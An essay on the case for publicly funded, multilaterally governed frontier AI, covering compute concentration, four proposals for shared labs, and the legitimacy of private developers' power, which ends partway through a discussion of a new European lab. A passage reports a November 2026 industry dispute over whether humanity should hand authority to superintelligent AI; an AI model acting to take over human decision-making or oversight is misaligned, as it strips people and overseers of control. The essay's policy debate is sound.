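# Legitimacy, resilience and equity as reasons for public multilateral AI

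## What public multilateral AI capacity is

Public multilateral AI is artificial intelligence that several governments fund and govern together, and that the public can use on fair terms. It is still mostly a proposal. Governments share supercomputers, and a few have paid for language models of their own, but at the end of 2026 no group of states runs a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Private companies run the frontier models, and the strongest released ones come from three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run, come from Chinese firms and are some months behind.

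Since about 2023, a number of researchers, campaigners and officials have argued that democracies should build their own AI capacity together. Some propose a research institute under European law, others propose a company that would compete with OpenAI, and at least one proposes an alliance project led by the United States.

### Who holds the computing power

Frontier models need enormous computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips working together in data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that in May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China 15%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford's AI governance group and its partners, gives a figure of 5% for the European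 Union. Its count for October 2025, measured in units of one Nvidia H100 chip, is 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 members combined, or about a fourteenth of the American total.

These figures cover only the clusters that Epoch AI knew about. They add up to about 1.4 million units, whereas Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock in May 2026 at about 20 million. Seven months of building cannot explain a gap that large, so the percentages are less reliable than they look.

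Newer estimates rely on customs records and on the fact that almost all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported in October that, by this method, the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and 78% of what the world added in the first half of 2026, so its lead is growing. China has about 10% of the compute. It has 18% of the chips, but relies more on weak ones. That leaves between 12% and 18% of the compute for everyone else, depending on which period the Chinese figure covers. There is no separate figure for Europe.

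Companies own most of this hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study of 500 systems, found that industry's share of the computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% by 2025 as the share held by governments and universities fell, according to a summary reprinted by Human Progress. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg sorted the notable models in Epoch AI's database by country and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

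Hosting AI production, or being home to the firms that carry it out, does not by itself give a government control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts the two separately. Swiss firms hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while production in Switzerland accounts for one; Vietnamese firms hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. Abecassis and colleagues write that the United States "controls" 75% of compute, but their figure measures where the machines are located. Inferring control from location is probably fair for the United States, since American firms own most of the machines and the US government decides which chips may leave the country. A German minister could not infer the same from an American company's data centre outside Frankfurt.

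### What makes AI public

"Public" can refer to who pays for an AI system, who owns it, who governs it or who may use it, and people easily confuse these meanings.

Public funding is the easiest of these to arrange, but it does the least to make AI capacity public. It can be a grant, free time on a state supercomputer or a promise to buy the product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the company had first looked for public money and found no interest (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025, *Airbus for AI*). If a ministry had agreed to fund OpenAI, the company would not have been public in any other way unless the ministry had asked for more.

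Ownership is about who holds the machines and the model's weights (its trained parameters) and can therefore sell them. The Finnish company Silo AI used supercomputers that Finland and the European Union had paid for, and in 2024 the American chipmaker AMD agreed to buy the company for $665 million.

Governance is the power to decide which models to train, when to release them and whom to put in charge. Access covers who may use the system, at what price and under what conditions. Access can be fair without open weights, just as a household can get clean water at a fair price without owning the waterworks.

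The most useful definition calls AI public when public bodies fund and govern it and people can use it on fair terms. It leaves out ownership because the history of utilities shows that ownership can vary. Tan and colleagues list three arrangements: the state enterprise, the private monopoly whose profits a regulator caps, and the concession, under which a private operator runs state-owned assets. Any of them could supply AI under a duty to serve everyone at an affordable price. State ownership is still useful as insurance, since a state that owns the model weights and the machines needs nobody's consent to keep them running.

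### What makes it multilateral

A multilateral body is one that several states set up and govern under agreed rules. A national body answers to one state, while a global body is open to every state, as most United Nations agencies are. "International" applies more loosely to anything that crosses a border, including OpenAI's deals with foreign governments under its OpenAI for Countries programme. Those agreements involve many states, but each state deals with the company separately and none has a vote.

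A practical test of whether a body is multilateral is how it settles disagreements among its members. A multilateral body settles them by a rule written beforehand, and the largest member can lose on at least some questions. If one government decides and the others hear about it afterwards, the arrangement is an alliance with a leader, even if its founding document describes it differently.

Most proposals address the middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China with enough money, talent or industry to contribute to advanced AI. Abecassis and colleagues call them "bridge powers" and say they lack the scale to sustain frontier development alone.

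### What capacity consists of

AI capacity is the computing power, data, staff and organisation needed to train, run and adapt models. Dividing it into four layers is useful but coarse, since Liu and Turobov distinguish 14 layers and 137 elements in the whole supply chain.

Compute is the bottom layer of AI capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Even a well-equipped public data centre would depend on American chips, as the Oxford authors concede, so a state can own its compute and still need a foreign supplier for more chips.

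Most of the data used to train a frontier model is already on the open internet. The expensive part is the material that experts write or label. Companies produce it privately and don't share it, but several governments could split the cost of producing their own.

The third layer is the models, and the fourth is inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Public programmes tend to neglect inference. Tan and colleagues complain about publicly funded models "that are not actually being used" because the laboratories that train them lack the skills and money to turn them into products.

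The layers also differ in their economics, which is why cooperation is useful. If training costs *F* and serving one user for a year costs *c*, a state with *n* users pays *F* + *cn* when it acts alone. If *k* states split the training bill equally, each pays *F*/*k* plus the full cost of serving its own users. Abecassis and colleagues start from about $480 million for the leading training run of 2025, assume that the cost grows 2.4 times a year, and arrive at $6.6 billion for 2028. Ten equal partners would then pay $660 million each. A laboratory must also pay for a cluster (they project $20.6 billion for the leading one in 2028) and for many failed experiments. They warn that all these projections need caution. But the case for sharing training costs does not depend on the exact sums, and it explains why every serious design pools the training of models, even though the designs differ over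 who should run them.

### Four hard cases

The first case is a private champion with state backing, such as Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada. In 2024 the Canadian government promised Cohere $240 million for compute. Taxpayers pay part of the cost, but shareholders choose the managers, who set the prices. Tan and colleagues note that such firms produce useful spillovers but are not accountable to the public, and that a foreign buyer may acquire them. A champion of this kind is not public AI, but it could become so under the same owners if the state attached a licence that capped prices, required the firm to serve any customer and gave a public body a say over what it built.

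Apertus, a language model released in September 2025, is a better candidate. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on text in more than a thousand languages and published the weights and training recipe under a licence that permits commercial use. It is public in all four senses. It is also a national model, backed by one state, and is well short of the frontier.

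Apertus also shows why inference deserves its own layer, since a model with 70 billion parameters is hard to run on a laptop. When Apertus was released, the telecoms company Swisscom offered it to Swiss businesses, and the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service, offered it to people elsewhere through a website and a programming interface. The Utility is hard to classify because it has a public purpose and generous terms, but it runs on computing time that its partners donate, and no public body governs it. If the partners stopped donating, people outside Switzerland would lose one of the main ways to use Apertus.

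Open and public AI overlap, but a model can be open without being public. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit organisation, releases its OLMo models with their weights, data and code, which is about as much access as anyone could ask for. Yet the institute answers to its own board. Nobody can take back weights that users have already downloaded, but those users have no claim on the next model.

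The last form is a shared supercomputer with no model. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and a group of states buy and run such machines, is both public and multilateral. Jupiter, its system in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips. These machines provide real capacity, but only in computing power. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) considers the EU's AI Factories, which give start-ups and academics access to machines of this sort, and finds them valuable but too small and scattered for frontier work, with no research strategy of their own. A hospital that loses its AI supplier cannot use a supercomputer as a replacement unless someone has already trained a model and is running it.

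### Four designs

Four proposals are detailed enough to compare. In a proposal for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Petropoulos and colleagues borrow the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Tan and colleagues take their model from Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments set up to compete with Boeing. The Oxford memo draws on both. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases its proposal on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allied money and a private contractor.

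| Proposal | Owner | Members | Product | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI, by Petropoulos and colleagues | A new EU legal body under the control of member governments | EU and associated European states, with the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Research programmes and general-purpose models | Open weights at first, tighter as risks grow |
| Airbus for AI, by Tan and colleagues | A consortium of national entities, some public and some private | Middle powers in Europe, Asia and North America | Frontier models and a single interface to them | Starts from existing open models; later policy unsettled |
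| Oxford blueprint, by Abecassis and colleagues | A partnership of states, legal form unspecified | "Bridge powers", with no fixed list | Frontier models, with a stress on reliability | For the founders to decide; licensing assumed |
| Allied partnership, by Belfield | The US government with allies and companies | The US and allied democracies | Frontier models from a cluster on US soil | Closed: a central interface or licensed weights |

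CERN for AI is the most multilateral proposal. Each member state would have one seat on the governing board, votes would depend partly on how much each had paid, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the director but stay out of daily business, and companies could only advise. Petropoulos and colleagues put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The institution would release models at three levels of access. Ordinary models would be open. Qualified firms could license the weights of models too dangerous to release openly. In extreme cases the institution would keep the weights and sell only the use of the model, so the public would get the least open access to the most capable systems.

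Tan and colleagues propose a business, the "Public AI Company", that would join up existing bodies such as Mistral, Cohere and the national computing centres of Spain and Japan. It would pool the costly early phase of training and leave each national entity to adapt the result to its own language and run it in local data centres. They would begin very small, with two laboratories, ten people, three months and about $150,000 of computing time, and they think this first step needs no high-level political approval. The project would be international at that point, but it would become multilateral only when governments took seats and agreed on rules. Since private firms may be among the partners, how public it became would depend on the terms each country set for its own partners.

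The Oxford paper mostly argues for a multilateral partnership and specifies few of its rules. It proposes a few core sites, costs and benefits shared in proportion to contributions, and managers with enough freedom to move fast. It leaves the choice between licensing, central service and open release to the founders, but is more definite that the partnership should use as little foreign-owned or foreign-hosted compute as possible. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, has also argued for a network of laboratories rather than a single one.

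Belfield's partnership differs from the other three proposals in how it would make decisions and what it would lead to. Belfield considers consensus, majority voting and votes by contribution, but expects the American government to reject all three because each risks gridlock or defeat. More likely, the American government would make the decisions and inform its allies, who would have the right to object and to leave. By the test of disagreement, this is a national project with partners. The other three proposals would add another source of frontier AI, whereas Belfield's, if it went well, would absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership.

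### Three separate reasons

The legitimacy argument is that whoever builds and runs advanced AI exercises power over other people, and that only bodies answerable to those people have the right to exercise that power. The resilience argument is that a society that relies on AI for essential functions needs a source that keeps working when a company, system or foreign government fails it. The equity argument is that everyone has a fair claim to use AI and share in its gains, and that shared public ownership would meet this claim better than the market does.

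Advocates usually offer these reasons together, and sometimes include one in the definition of another. Belfield defines a legitimate project as one that people widely accept as fair or right and that "broadly distributes the benefits of advanced AI". The second condition is equity. The first depends on what people believe, and people can accept a power that has no right to rule them. Under this definition, a project that shared its profits generously would rate well on legitimacy even if only one government had any say in it.

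Legitimacy, resilience and equity are independent reasons, and each can stand without the other two. On legitimacy, a committed democrat might object to private firms making decisions for all of humanity. One publicly governed laboratory with no competitors, selling its services at market prices, would fully meet that objection, but it would be a single point of failure and would do nothing for the poor. On resilience, a health minister might accept OpenAI's right to run its business, have no view on how the profits are shared, and want only for hospitals to keep working when the service stops. A reserve contract with a domestic company could be enough. On equity, a development economist who cares only about access might do best to buy the leading American model in bulk and hand out vouchers for it, but this would leave an unaccountable company in charge and a whole population dependent on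 it.

Legitimacy, resilience and equity can call for different institutions, and the same fact can weaken one of these reasons while hardly affecting another. If a public model were always a year behind the frontier, the resilience argument would hardly suffer, because a backup only has to be good enough. The equity argument would be weakened more, because people who had been promised a fair share would be getting an older model.

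## Legitimacy: the case against leaving frontier AI to private companies

Power is legitimate when whoever holds it has the right to exercise it. Philosophers usually use the word in this sense, and the legitimacy objection to private control of frontier AI depends on it. Sociologists and many lawyers instead call power legitimate when people believe it is rightful. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) takes this second view on practical grounds, because when the belief fades, rulers have to rely on surveillance and force, which makes their rule fragile. That is a good reason to care what people believe, but belief can't settle who has the right to rule, since people have supported usurpers and distrusted honest courts.

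Having a say in a decision strongly affects how fair people think it is. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among group members. Participants thought the algorithm fairer when they could try out other divisions, discuss them and overrule it, but not when its rules were explained to them. Even so, 80% of the groups kept the algorithm's division. Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that being heard matters independently of the result, though they acknowledge that participants may simply have noticed that the division was already good. In either case, a company might win the same confidence by holding a consultation that it was free to ignore.

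Legality is different again. A company may be within the law when it withdraws a model overnight from everyone who relies on it, and the law may be a bad one. Trust is a prediction about how someone will behave, and a patient could have excellent grounds for trusting a surgeon who has no licence. As for good results, Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates three questions about any power: what it is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. Good results answer only the question of what the power is for. (Lazar keeps the word "legitimacy" for how people use power and calls the right to hold it "authority". Here legitimacy covers both.)

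### The argument in five steps

1. The companies that develop frontier AI exercise power over people. They decide what their systems will do, say, refuse and value, and who may use them.
2. Anyone who exercises such power must be able to justify it to the people subject to it.
3. Consent, the freedom to leave, public authorisation or accountability could justify it.
4. Private developers have too little of these.
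5. Private developers' control of frontier AI is therefore not legitimate.

As worded, the third step is too weak. If something not on the list could also justify the power, such as a developer's superior competence, companies might lack everything on the list and still be justified in holding it. The argument works only if the list is complete, so its defenders also have to show that competence is not enough. "Too little" is also a matter of degree, and the conclusion could hold for some kinds of decisions companies make about AI but not others.

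### How developers exercise power

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Governing means settling, applying and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. In *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) argues that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude govern their users in this sense, and supports this by describing how companies train the chatbots.

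A company first teaches a language model to follow instructions. One copy then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and another copy ranks each pair against written principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The company uses these rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and uses the scores to adjust the chatbot until it reliably answers in the preferred way. Engineers usually describe this as controlling the model, but Lazar thinks its real target is the user, who can no longer get instructions for a bomb or an agent to deceive a stranger.

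Most people are glad of such refusals, but this kind of control is unusual. Anyone willing to risk the penalty can break a law, whereas a refusal trained into a model leaves the user nothing to disobey. The company can also change the rule for all its users at once, and the model adapts the rule to each conversation.

Companies also decide who gets access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners instead of releasing it publicly. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, accepts that this may have been the responsible choice but objects that one firm made it alone, without public deliberation or accountability to anyone.

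A sceptic may reply that declining to help someone is not a use of power. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. The assistant claims no authority over its owner, because it gives no order. It coerces the owner only if there is no other reasonable way to buy meat, just as a vegan supermarket coerces nobody when there is an ordinary supermarket nearby.

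They are right about coercion, but one-way control is broader. A company whose model drafts letters, screens job applicants and answers medical questions can shape many lives without coercing anyone, including the lives of people who are not its customers. Lazar's definition is so broad that it also covers the power people have over those whose love for them is unrequited. Lazar accepts this and answers that the need for justification rises with the stakes, and is greatest when someone uses power to govern. On that reading, the first step holds for decisions about releasing a model, training its values and choosing its users, but it has little bearing on a single refusal.

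### Why such power needs a justification

The argument usually starts from John Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, set out in *Political Liberalism* (1993), which holds that political power is fully proper only when its holders follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably accept. Rawls was writing about the state, whose power is coercive and hard to escape, so anyone who applies the principle to an AI company has to show that the company's power is similar enough.

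In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson argues that government exists wherever some people can give orders to others and punish disobedience, and that it is private when the governed have no say in it and no standing to demand reasons. Her main example is the American workplace, where an employer may dismiss workers for what they do in their own time. The example doesn't apply directly to chatbots, because users don't take orders from the developer, but her more general point that a business's power can be political still applies.

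Philip Pettit's theory of domination fits users better because it doesn't depend on orders. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never do. A kindly master's slave may live comfortably, but only while the kindness lasts, and has reason to flatter the master. Wielinga and Buijsman prefer the political theorist Iris Marion Young's version, which is about institutions. In her account, people are dominated if others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no control in return. A small firm that has built its product on one company's model fits both descriptions. The company can raise the price, retire the model or change how it behaves, and the firm has no comparable power over the company.

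Lazar rejects Pettit's standard because nobody could remove the possibility of interference. He instead considers how likely wrongful interference is, and reaches a similar conclusion. Power over people exposes them to the risk of wrongful interference and puts them lower in a hierarchy. If that power extends over a whole society, the society is not governing itself.

Joseph Raz's service conception of authority offers the best support for the view that competence is enough for legitimacy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate over people if they would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A patient might well do better to follow a very good medical model than to guess at a dose, and this doesn't depend on an election.

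But Raz's test applies person by person and subject by subject, so someone who knows the right dose of a drug has no authority over what the patient may read. Raz also allowed that some decisions are more important to make for oneself than to make well. And his theory explains when people should follow directives, whereas a company that withdraws a model removes an option without issuing a directive. So although the theory gives people a reason to heed good advice from an AI system, it gives the company behind the system little right to choose everyone's options.

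Lazar goes further and says that using power wisely is never enough, because the community must also have authorised whoever uses it. He mostly assumes this rather than proving it. A reader who thinks that the right to govern belongs to whoever governs best will reject the third step of his argument.

### Consent and the freedom to leave

Users accept a company's terms when they sign up. Their consent gives the company some legitimacy, but less when they don't know what they are accepting. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it did not disclose the model's size or training data. Users also cannot consent for other people the technology affects, such as a job applicant whose application an employer feeds to a chatbot.

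The freedom to leave is a much better defence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers, and Chinese open-weight models let people avoid all three. According to Stanger, in May 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft announced a laptop chip that can run a model with 120 billion parameters. Steingrüber and Baum point out that a good supply of differently trained AIs would prevent coercion even if experts chose every model's values without consulting the public.

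Switching chatbots is harder than it looks because users can't transfer the history that makes a chatbot useful to them. Stanger would give users a right to take that history with them, as they can take a phone number to a new network. This modest rule could remove the obstacle, so the difficulty of switching is a weak argument against private control itself.

Anderson replies more boldly to the same defence of the workplace. She says that calling workers free because they can resign is like denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. The comparison is too strong for people who can switch chatbots, which may take only an afternoon, while emigrants give up their homes and often their language. It fits better for people who never had the choice, such as a patient whose hospital has picked the model or a clerk whose employer insists on one.

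The freedom to leave does much to justify a company's control over its chatbot's manners and ordinary refusals, but almost nothing to justify its control over what gets built and released, because those decisions can affect people whichever model they use. If a company releases a system that helps an amateur make a pathogen, its rivals' customers are in as much danger as its own. Competition may add to that danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives increasingly see a race they can't safely slow on their own, and are urging governments and others to impose restraint on the whole field.

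### Companies already obey elected governments

AI companies pay taxes and obey court orders, and a legislature could ban them. A defender of private control can therefore argue that the public has authorised them, at least by leaving them alone.

However, a parliament that hasn't forbidden something hasn't thereby authorised anyone to do it on the public's behalf. Chiara Cordelli's *The Privatized State* (2020) makes a similar argument even against firms that have contracts to do public work, such as running prisons or welfare programmes. No contract covers every case, so the firm's staff must use their own judgement about other people's rights. Cordelli argues that a private body doing this imposes its own will where it should be acting in the name of all. Her argument applies to an AI company that decides which strangers may have help with dangerous biology, but not to companies designing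 ordinary products, because that requires no public mandate.

The public also can't easily see the rules that do exist. Stanger describes an American scheme from June 2026 in which companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The tests that determine which models it covers are classified, and the government will not publish the detailed framework. Lazar argues that secret authority of this kind defeats itself. If a town picked 100 litter wardens by lottery and kept no record of their names, a warden who told a passer-by to pick something up couldn't prove the appointment, so the passer-by would have no reason to obey, even though the town had chosen the warden.

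*Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each called in writing for regulation of frontier AI, which suggests they don't think governments have it under control. Even the best American regulation could authorise the companies' power only over people who can vote in the United States, and users in Lyon or Nairobi have no part in electing Congress.

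Companies have sometimes tried to hold themselves accountable. Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its content decisions, and eventually gave it more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting or warning the board. Stanger concludes that when a company sets up its own overseer, the company decides what it may oversee and how long it exists.

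OpenAI made a more modest attempt in 2023, when it paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. It had no obligation to adopt what they produced. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and suggest that other forms of participation may have to come from outside the industry.

### Himmelreich's objection

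Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand meets no real need for legitimation and duplicates existing institutions. In his view, participation also takes time and money, which leads to injustices of its own, and it creates moral blind spots. He considers it the wrong kind of response to the injustices that worry its supporters. He would instead improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions.

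Most of this does not affect the five-step argument. The argument requires public authorisation or accountability, and an elected parliament with a competent regulator could provide both without asking citizens to sit on committees. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) want AI to be democratically legitimate but prefer indirect oversight, because they think direct participation would cost too much and burden those who took part.

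A more serious objection is that AI needs no legitimation of its own. According to Wielinga and Buijsman, Himmelreich accepts that coercion or a pervasive effect on people's lives creates a need for democratic legitimation. But he argues that AI never has a pervasive effect by itself, because it is always part of an institution that already had the power in question. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that search engines and social networks have pervasive effects only because of their algorithms.

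Himmelreich seems right about many uses of AI. A benefits office that adopts a fraud detector was powerful before it bought the software, and the citizens it wrongs should complain to the office. ChatGPT has no such older institution behind it. The institution is OpenAI, and its power needs a justification, which is the point of the five-step argument. Himmelreich's objection therefore helps to identify the problem, which is that people need legitimate control over the organisations that make the important decisions about AI. The technology itself doesn't require a special form of democracy.

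Whether public participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions depends on how far their authority extends. A citizens' assembly on diagnostic models would add little where a medical regulator already decides which ones hospitals may use, but nobody has comparable authority over what Anthropic trains next. Participation also need not be prohibitively expensive. When fake investment adverts flooded Taiwan in 2024, its digital ministry used a text-message lottery to recruit 447 citizens, who deliberated online. Support for compulsory transparency about algorithms fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the drawbacks, and nearly nine in ten backed making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, the government drew on the results in an anti-fraud law. However, the assembly addressed a narrow question and a legislature was ready to act on its answer, whereas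 the values of a general-purpose model are a much broader question.

### A developer that always behaves well

Legitimacy depends on more than results. People could still have a complaint against a company that never abused its position, even if its refusals were sensible, its prices were fair and its models did enormous good.

On Pettit's view, the users of a beneficial AI company are still in the position of a slave with a kindly master, because the company could change course after a sale, a bad year or a new appointment, and no one outside could stop it. On Lazar's less absolute view, a sufficiently good purpose could make the company's power permissible on balance, but something would still be wrong with it, which is a reason to look for a way of doing the same good under public control. Lazar's view seems better because it doesn't require anyone to shut down a beneficial company, and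 it explains why people might reasonably want more than the company's good behaviour.

Lazar argues that people cannot authorise or check a power if they can't find out how its holders use it, and a frontier company keeps much of the relevant evidence to itself. Outsiders would have to take even a perfect record largely on trust.

### A model that follows principles drafted by the public

Abiri thinks that a constitution written by a company leaves AI opaque, because nobody can fully follow how a model reaches a particular decision. It also lacks a political community, because a private firm writes principles for everybody that no self-governing public has debated or adopted. Abiri's alternative is Public Constitutional AI, in which citizens would help draft a constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations. Developers would then be required, or given strong incentives,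 to use that constitution in training every frontier model that operates in the jurisdiction. Abiri presents this as a thought experiment, and assumes that training a model on written principles works as well as its developers say.

If the law required companies to adopt the public's principles for their models, that would answer a large part of the objection, because the public would have authorised the values that shape what models say and refuse. But the public's control would be loose. Lazar notes that the clauses of Claude's first constitution overlapped, conflicted and were unranked, so the model itself did most of the interpreting. A constitution for models also would not govern when a company releases them, what it charges or what it builds next. And a company that adopted the public's principles voluntarily could drop them, as Facebook dropped its rules.

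Steingrüber and Baum argue that any democratic procedure for drafting the text rests on moral assumptions, such as the equality of votes, that some of the people affected may reject. They add that a deeply divided public may agree on so little that the text barely constrains anything. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, has the opposite worry, that calls for "democratic" AI can become a way of pressing one contested ethical view on everyone.

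Their analysis of coercion sharpens Masley's worry. An assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce its owner as long as another assistant will buy it. If every frontier model in a country had to follow the same constitution, there might be no alternative, and a refusal that was merely annoying would become coercive. Public Constitutional AI would give citizens a say in the values models follow, but it would take away some of their freedom to switch to a model with different ones. A short constitution that covered only grave dangers would reduce this loss of freedom, but it would also leave more of a model's values to its developer.

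### A developer carrying out a government's order

The American government twice intervened to restrict or delay access to frontier models in the early summer of 2026. If it orders a company to withhold a model from certain users, the government is making the decision, and its legitimacy matters more than the company's.

For Americans, the order may be legitimate if the government acts within its legal powers, gives public reasons and lets people challenge it in court. But foreign users have given that government no authority over them. An Italian hospital that loses the model has no vote and perhaps no court to appeal to, so for the hospital one unaccountable power has replaced another. An order from a dictatorship would give a company no public authority over anyone, even at home. Obeying a government therefore makes a company's power legitimate only over the people to whom that government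 answers, and only for what the order specifies. A company that receives a vague instruction and fills in the details is again in the position that Cordelli criticises.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leading figures in the AI industry argued publicly over how much decision-making people should ever hand to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

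Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he told *The New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He has also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. A spokesperson for Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

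Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, *Newsweek*, 2026) reported that he distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

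Castro observes that the executives may be closer in practice than their language suggests, but who they are matters more for legitimacy. Nearly everyone in the argument runs or works for a company that will decide how much to automate. The one elected official Mills quotes, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, was commenting in an interview. Amodei wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build the next generation of AI, but at present the people best placed to supervise that work are the developers' employees. He may be sincere about democratic processes and still be deciding, inside his company, questions that those processes have not addressed.

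Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described company leaders pressing competing blueprints for superintelligence on Washington in August. The companies wrote the blueprints, which is evidence that they set the agenda. The episode is weaker evidence that they make the final decisions, because they would have had little reason to lobby Washington if it had no power to decide.

### The gap between the conclusion and public AI

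If the argument succeeds, at least for decisions about which frontier systems to build and release, then private companies lack the right to make those decisions alone. Showing that governments should build AI would take a further argument.

Stanger agrees with most of the argument but wants civil society to build the alternative, starting with a federation of 100 to 150 institutions such as public libraries, which would cost roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. A legislature could also leave development to private companies and regulate it, which might provide the missing accountability for less money.

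*Policy 101*, a Harvard primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, recommends publicly owned AI as a counterbalance to private companies. Another provider would make users freer to leave those companies, but would give them no say over what OpenAI or Anthropic releases. If the most serious complaint is that a few companies can expose everyone to a dangerous system, adding another frontier developer would not address it and might make the race worse.

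A public laboratory would also have to decide what its models refuse and who may use them. It would hold the same kind of power as the companies and need the same kind of justification, whether one government ran it or several. Anyone who argues for public AI from the failings of private control must therefore show that a public laboratory would take over or restrain the companies' power, that it would have a better right to that power, and that regulating private developers would not work as well.

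## Whether a lab run by several governments would be legitimate

Public ownership changes who makes decisions about frontier models, but it doesn't show that the new decision-makers have a right to make them, since a dictator's laboratory would also be public property. A laboratory owned by several governments would therefore need the same justification as a private developer: consent, the freedom to leave, public authorisation or accountability.

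A real candidate for such a lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit research laboratory that will combine public computing time with private money. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. The founders plan to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets EU states run a digital project together. The Commission has yet to approve the consortium, so its rules can probably still change.

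### Input, output and process

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two ways in which a government can be legitimate. It has input legitimacy when its decisions follow from what citizens want (government by the people), and output legitimacy when its decisions solve citizens' problems (government for the people). Scharpf thought the European Union had to rely mainly on output legitimacy, which requires only that people have some interests in common. Under majority rule, the losers have to make sacrifices for people they regard as members of the same community, and he thought Europeans did not share enough of an identity for that.

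A new AI laboratory would have little of either kind of legitimacy. Hardly anyone votes for a party because of its policy on releasing models, and a laboratory has no results to show before it has trained a model. Even later, good results alone wouldn't make the laboratory legitimate, because they don't settle who should hold power, as Lazar argues about private power.

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2012) adds throughput, the process between input and output. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) divides it into efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. Suppose the laboratory's council withholds a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The decision has input legitimacy if elected governments appointed the council, and output legitimacy if it prevents harm. It has throughput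 legitimacy if the council heard the vaccine researchers who wanted the model, published its reasons and allowed an appeal.

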